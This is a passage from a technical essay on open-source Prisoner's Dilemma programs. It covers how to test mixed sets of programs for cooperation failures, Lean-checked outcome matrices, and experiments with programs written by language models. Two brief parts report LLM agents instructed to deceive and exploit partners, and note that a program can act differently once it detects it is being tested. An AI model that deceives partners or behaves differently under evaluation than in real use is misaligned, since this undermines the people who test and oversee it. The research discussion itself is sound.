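| Every pair cooperates, but A, B and C all keep their units | Cured in PA+2 | Cured | Cured if B adopts it | No | B and C can contribute without A |
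| PrudentBot's search is too weak for WaitFairBot | Only if its first test is stronger too | No | No | No | No |
| Simulations multiply | No | No | No | Cured | Two programs that run only each other finish |
| Punishment falls on the wrong player | No | No | No | Cured | No |
| One program never contributes | No | No | No | No | The others gain if they are more than half of the group |

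## Testing a mixed set of programs

Each of these repairs fixes only some failures, so anyone who maintains a mixed set first has to find out which failures it contains. Ten programs form 45 pairs, 120 triples and, in all, 1,013 groups of two or more. How many of these groups need testing depends on which game the programs will play and which programs can meet.

### Pairs, then triples, then larger groups

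1. Run every pair, and every program against a copy of itself. Record each move and the reason for it: the program found a proof, searched without finding one, or ran out of time.
2. For pair games, look up every triple in the resulting matrix. This needs no new runs.
3. For the group game, run every triple, then every group of four, and so on.
4. When a group fails, look inside it for the smallest group that also fails.
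5. Replace the members of that group one at a time to find out whose test is responsible.

There is a quick way to do step 2. Let dᵢ be the number of partners that program i cooperates with, and let t be the number of triples in which all three pairs cooperate. Then the number of non-transitive triples is

Σ dᵢ(dᵢ − 1)/2 − 3t.

The sum counts every pair of partners that share a middle program. It counts a fully cooperating triple three times, once for each member, so we subtract three for each such triple. In the earlier matrix of six programs, FairBot has three partners, CooperateBot and X have two each, PrudentBot has one, and one triple cooperates fully. The formula gives 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 3 = 2, which matches the two triples found by hand.

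A matrix in which every pair cooperates shows that the programs will cooperate in pair games, at least with the versions, search limits and computers tested. It shows much less about the group game, where the same matrix was compatible with zero, two or three contributors. A failing pair doesn't show that a larger group will fail either, because three programs that each require two other contributors fail in pairs but succeed together. A tester therefore can't skip a large group just because a smaller group inside it has passed or failed.

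As programs are added, there are soon too many groups to test them all. Twenty programs form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, but more than a million groups of all sizes. If we know which groups will meet, we can test only those. Otherwise we can test a random sample. If 1 per cent of groups fail, 299 randomly chosen groups have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. Likewise, if a group's programs use random numbers and the group fails in 1 per cent of runs, 299 runs have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

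Edits also require new tests. If one of ten programs is changed, the new version is in 9 pairs, 36 triples and a total of 511 groups of two or more.

### Finding whose test fails

FairBot is a good replacement because it cooperates with any partner that provably cooperates with it. In a failing pair, we put FairBot in place of each program in turn:

| Failing pair | FairBot replaces the first | FairBot replaces the second | Diagnosis |
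|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot and FairBot | both cooperate | both defect | The first program refuses |
| PrudentBot and X | both cooperate | both cooperate | The two tests don't match |
| List programs A and C | both defect | both defect | Each program refuses on its own account |

In the last row, A and C both reject FairBot because it isn't on either program's list, so repairing only one of them wouldn't help.

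The group in which every pair cooperated but nobody contributed makes a harder test case. A had a DefectBot test, B required at least one other contributor, and C required all the others. FairBot's natural equivalent in a group requires a proof that all the others contribute, which is exactly C's test. Stage tables give these results:

| Program replaced | Replaced by CooperateBot | Replaced by FairBot |
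|---|---|---|
| A | everyone contributes | everyone contributes |
| B | only CooperateBot contributes | everyone contributes |
| C | B and CooperateBot contribute | nobody contributes |

Replacing either A or B with FairBot restores cooperation, so the failure comes from how their two tests combine. Replacing C with FairBot changes nothing, because C already uses FairBot's test.

The CooperateBot column would be misleading on its own. CooperateBot contributes alongside DefectBot, so it fails A's DefectBot test, and when it replaces B, the group still fails, but for a new reason. CooperateBot remains useful for testing whether a program will exploit a partner that cooperates unconditionally. Replacing C with CooperateBot shows that A will.

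On a real computer, DupocBot has to replace FairBot. If DupocBot fails, a higher search limit is worth trying before concluding that the other programs caused the failure.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which programs could read each other's source code. The 21 entries played in pairs. The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random.

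The result depended on which other programs entered, and winning a contest isn't the same as maximising one's own score, so it doesn't follow that reading code is unhelpful. Among the three list programs, for example, B came first with 6 points, but all three would have tied on 6 if A and C had cooperated. If only first place matters, B's author benefits when A and C don't cooperate.

Random moves also make a matrix from a single run unreliable. Suppose that three programs each toss a fair coin in every match. Each pair cooperates with probability 1/4, so exactly two of the three pairs cooperate with probability 3 × (1/4)² × (3/4), or about 14 per cent. The matrix would then show a non-transitive triple even though the programs are identical, and the next run would probably not show one.

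### Counting triples in a published matrix

Duclaux and colleagues transcribed some of that tournament's programs and added programs from the literature and some of their own. They published the outcome of every pair in a set of eight and a set of twelve, so we can count the non-transitive triples.

Six of the eight are familiar: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, EBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does. OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. Of the 56 triples, 10 are non-transitive:

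| Middle program | Partners that don't cooperate with each other |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | OBot exploits TitForTatBot; DupocBot exploits CupodBot; OBot and DupocBot both defect; OBot and CupodBot both defect |
| TitForTatBot | DupocBot exploits CupodBot |
| CupodBot | DBot exploits CooperateBot; EBot exploits CooperateBot; TitForTatBot exploits DBot; TitForTatBot exploits EBot; EBot exploits DBot |

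In only two of the ten cases, the two programs that fail to cooperate both defect. In the other eight, one defects while the other cooperates, and the defector's author has no reason to fix the failure because the defector benefits from it.

Two of the 28 pairs, DupocBot with DBot and DupocBot with EBot, are not fully settled. DupocBot exploits each opponent unless a certain proof about that pair fits within its search limit. If both proofs fit, both pairs cooperate. The number of non-transitive triples then rises from 10 to 17, because DupocBot gains two partners that don't cooperate with each other or with its existing partners.

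The larger set adds CIMCIC and three new programs. DIMDID defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's. The other two are "trolls", which cooperate with everyone except DupocBot and CupodBot, respectively. If no open pair cooperates, 50 of the 220 triples are non-transitive, 17 of them with mutual defection. Half of the 50 have CooperateBot (15) or TitForTatBot (10) in the middle.

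These proportions describe two chosen sets, not programs in general. The trolls, for example, were included in the larger set to cause problems for particular programs.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated 1,000 populations of the eight programs, starting in random proportions. They matched the programs in pairs and let those with above-average payoffs become more common. When they counted the two unsettled pairs as failures, every population ended in full cooperation. Only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot survived in any population, and all three survived in 955 of them. These three all cooperate with one another, so eliminating the other programs removed every non-transitive triple. When they counted the unsettled pairs as cooperating instead, 959 populations reached full cooperation and 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped. These results don't help an author whose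 program has to work with a fixed set of partners.

### Outcomes checked by machine

Duclaux and colleagues obtained their matrix by proving what each program does and having Lean check the proofs. They didn't run the programs because searching through all proofs up to a given length, though finite, is far too slow in practice. The twelve programs form 78 pairings, including each program with its own copy. Lean verified definite outcomes for 69 of them. For the other 9, it verified what happens both when the relevant proof fits within the search limit and when it doesn't.

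The whole project has about 159,000 lines. Language models wrote most of them, but Lean checks every step regardless of who wrote it. A reader has to trust Lean itself, an existing library of logic, and ten definitions that describe the programs and the proof system. If one of those definitions didn't match the intended program, the theorem would be correct but about something else.

This kind of checking has already caught an error. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. DIMCID defects against every opponent once its search limit is large enough, but they had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q". A proof of p would also prove "p or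 q", so it would make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, p is therefore provable whatever the opponent does.

The project also shows that PrudentBot has a version with limited proof search, but this version may cooperate with nobody. Its proof that DupocBot defects against DefectBot has to fit within its search limit, and nobody knows whether it does when PrudentBot and DupocBot have the same limit. If the proof doesn't fit, PrudentBot defects even against its own copies. If it does, PrudentBot cooperates with its copies, DupocBot, EBot and CIMCIC. The triple of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot therefore carries over to equal search limits only if the proof fits.

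### Programs written by language models

If language models write the programs, they have to understand other programs' code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' class names were hidden, and 84 per cent when all names in the code were scrambled.

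That is impressive for one judgement, but a mixed group of three needs six, because each program has to judge two others. If each judgement is right with probability 0.88 and the errors are independent, all six are right only 46 per cent of the time. The test was also easier than a real encounter, because the opponent always cooperated.

In a second experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each agent had one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to maximise it without deception or exploitation, or to maximise it using deception where useful. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Both agents could then read the previous programs and write new ones. Each match had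 ten rounds of writing, including the first. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing of goals ten times.

The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate which goals would spread, pure payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

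We can't count non-transitive triples in these results, because the payoffs are averages for each goal and not outcomes for particular programs. Programs from different runs also never played each other. The final programs from the ten runs of one pairing would give 20 programs and 190 pairs. Testing every pair would show whether programs that work well with the partner they developed alongside also work well with programs from other runs. They would all still come from one model, so the test would provide little evidence about programs by different authors.

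In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), two agents took turns rewriting their programs. On each turn, o4-mini read the other agent's code, wrote a program intended as the best response, and revised it using error messages and game results. In three simple coordination games, the agents quickly found the best joint outcome. In a harder task, where both had to reach food on a grid and pick it up together, their results varied widely and got worse towards the end.

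Both agents receive the same payoff in the coordination games, so neither can gain by exploiting the other. The finished programs also aren't conditional programs, because only the language model reads the other agent's code, and it does so while writing the program. If the partner later changes its code, the program can't respond until the model rewrites it.

### Numbers in place of code

Modern AI systems usually consist of long lists of numerical parameters, which a proof search can't easily handle. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces each program with such parameters. In its simplest model, player i chooses a number θᵢ and cooperates with probability σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number.

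Suppose both players start at 0, where each cooperates half the time, and each adjusts its number in whatever direction raises its own payoff. Raising θᵢ makes player i cooperate more, which lowers its payoff, but it also makes the other player cooperate more, which raises it. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, the gain is larger than the loss if γ is greater than 3/7. Todorov and colleagues found that their simulations changed from defection to cooperation close to the predicted value of γ.

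They define the model for any number of players but test it only with two. The calculation extends easily to the group game, where contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1/3 of a unit and each other player's contribution raises it by 2/3. If all three players respond to one another, raising θᵢ also raises the other two players' contributions, so each player moves towards contributing if (4/3)γ > 1/3, or γ > 1/4.

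Suppose that A and B respond to each other, and so do B and C, but A and C don't. B still raises its number if γ is above 1/4, because two players respond to it. Only one player responds to A, and only one to C, so each raises its number only if (2/3)γ exceeds 1/3, that is, if γ is above 1/2. If γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, B raises its number while A and C lower theirs. How much each player contributes depends on its partners' numbers as well as its own. If all three adjust at the same rate, B starts to contribute more only when γ is above about 0.31, and A and C only when it is above about 0.39, compared with 1/4 when everyone responds to everyone. So the missing connection between A and C can matter here too, even without a yes-or-no test, although these figures give only the initial direction of change.

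None of these experiments put three different programs into one game:

| Work | What plays | Players per game | Non-transitive triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duclaux and colleagues | 12 written programs | 2 | 50 of 220 |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Programs written by one language model | 2 | Can't be counted from averages |
| Lin and colleagues | Programs that one model adapts to a partner | 2 | No results for pairs within a larger set |
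| Todorov and colleagues | Numerical parameters | 2 | No results for pairs within a larger set |

The evidence for non-transitive triples includes a published matrix, but the evidence that a group can fail to cooperate even when all its pairs do comes only from calculations.

### Reading code and watching behaviour

Many programs will have some information about their partners without access to their partners' code. Duclaux and colleagues studied this by giving each of their eight programs a probability for every possible opponent. A program checks whether it would cooperate with each one, then cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. A higher α makes a program more cautious.

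They then varied how much the probabilities reveal. With eight equally likely opponents, identifying the right one takes 3 bits of information, and *transparency* is the share of this information that a program receives on average. In one version, the programs most easily confused are those that behave alike against the eight opponents. In the other, they are those with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

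| Caution α | Similar behaviour is confused | Similar code is confused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these values, and none did below them, where nearly all ended in mutual defection. At α = 0.8, a program needs a little under half of the 3 bits if the signal reflects behaviour. These thresholds again depend on the assumption that the unsettled pairs fail. If those pairs cooperate, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also occurs in separate ranges of lower transparency.

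When DupocBot has only partial information about its opponent, it loses a protection it has when it reads the opponent's code. It may cooperate because most of the likely opponents would cooperate with it, and then meet one that defects. Similar behaviour is also a poor guide to which programs cooperate with each other. DupocBot's moves differ from TitForTatBot's against two of the eight opponents, and from CupodBot's against two, yet DupocBot cooperates with TitForTatBot and exploits CupodBot.

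Duclaux and colleagues also prove a limit on what observation can achieve. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move the player chooses in the real encounter, then pure program equilibria can sustain only the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Black-box testing has this problem whenever a program can distinguish the tests from the real encounter, because its author can change what it does outside the tests without affecting any test result.

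In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the programs used the opponent's code most in the first round of writing. That use then fell sharply as the agents began to write programs that responded to the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. That works with a partner they meet repeatedly, but a conditional program that acts only once has no such history. It could at most observe how its partner treats others, which is misleading in a non-transitive triple because C could watch A cooperate with B any number of times and A could still defect against C.
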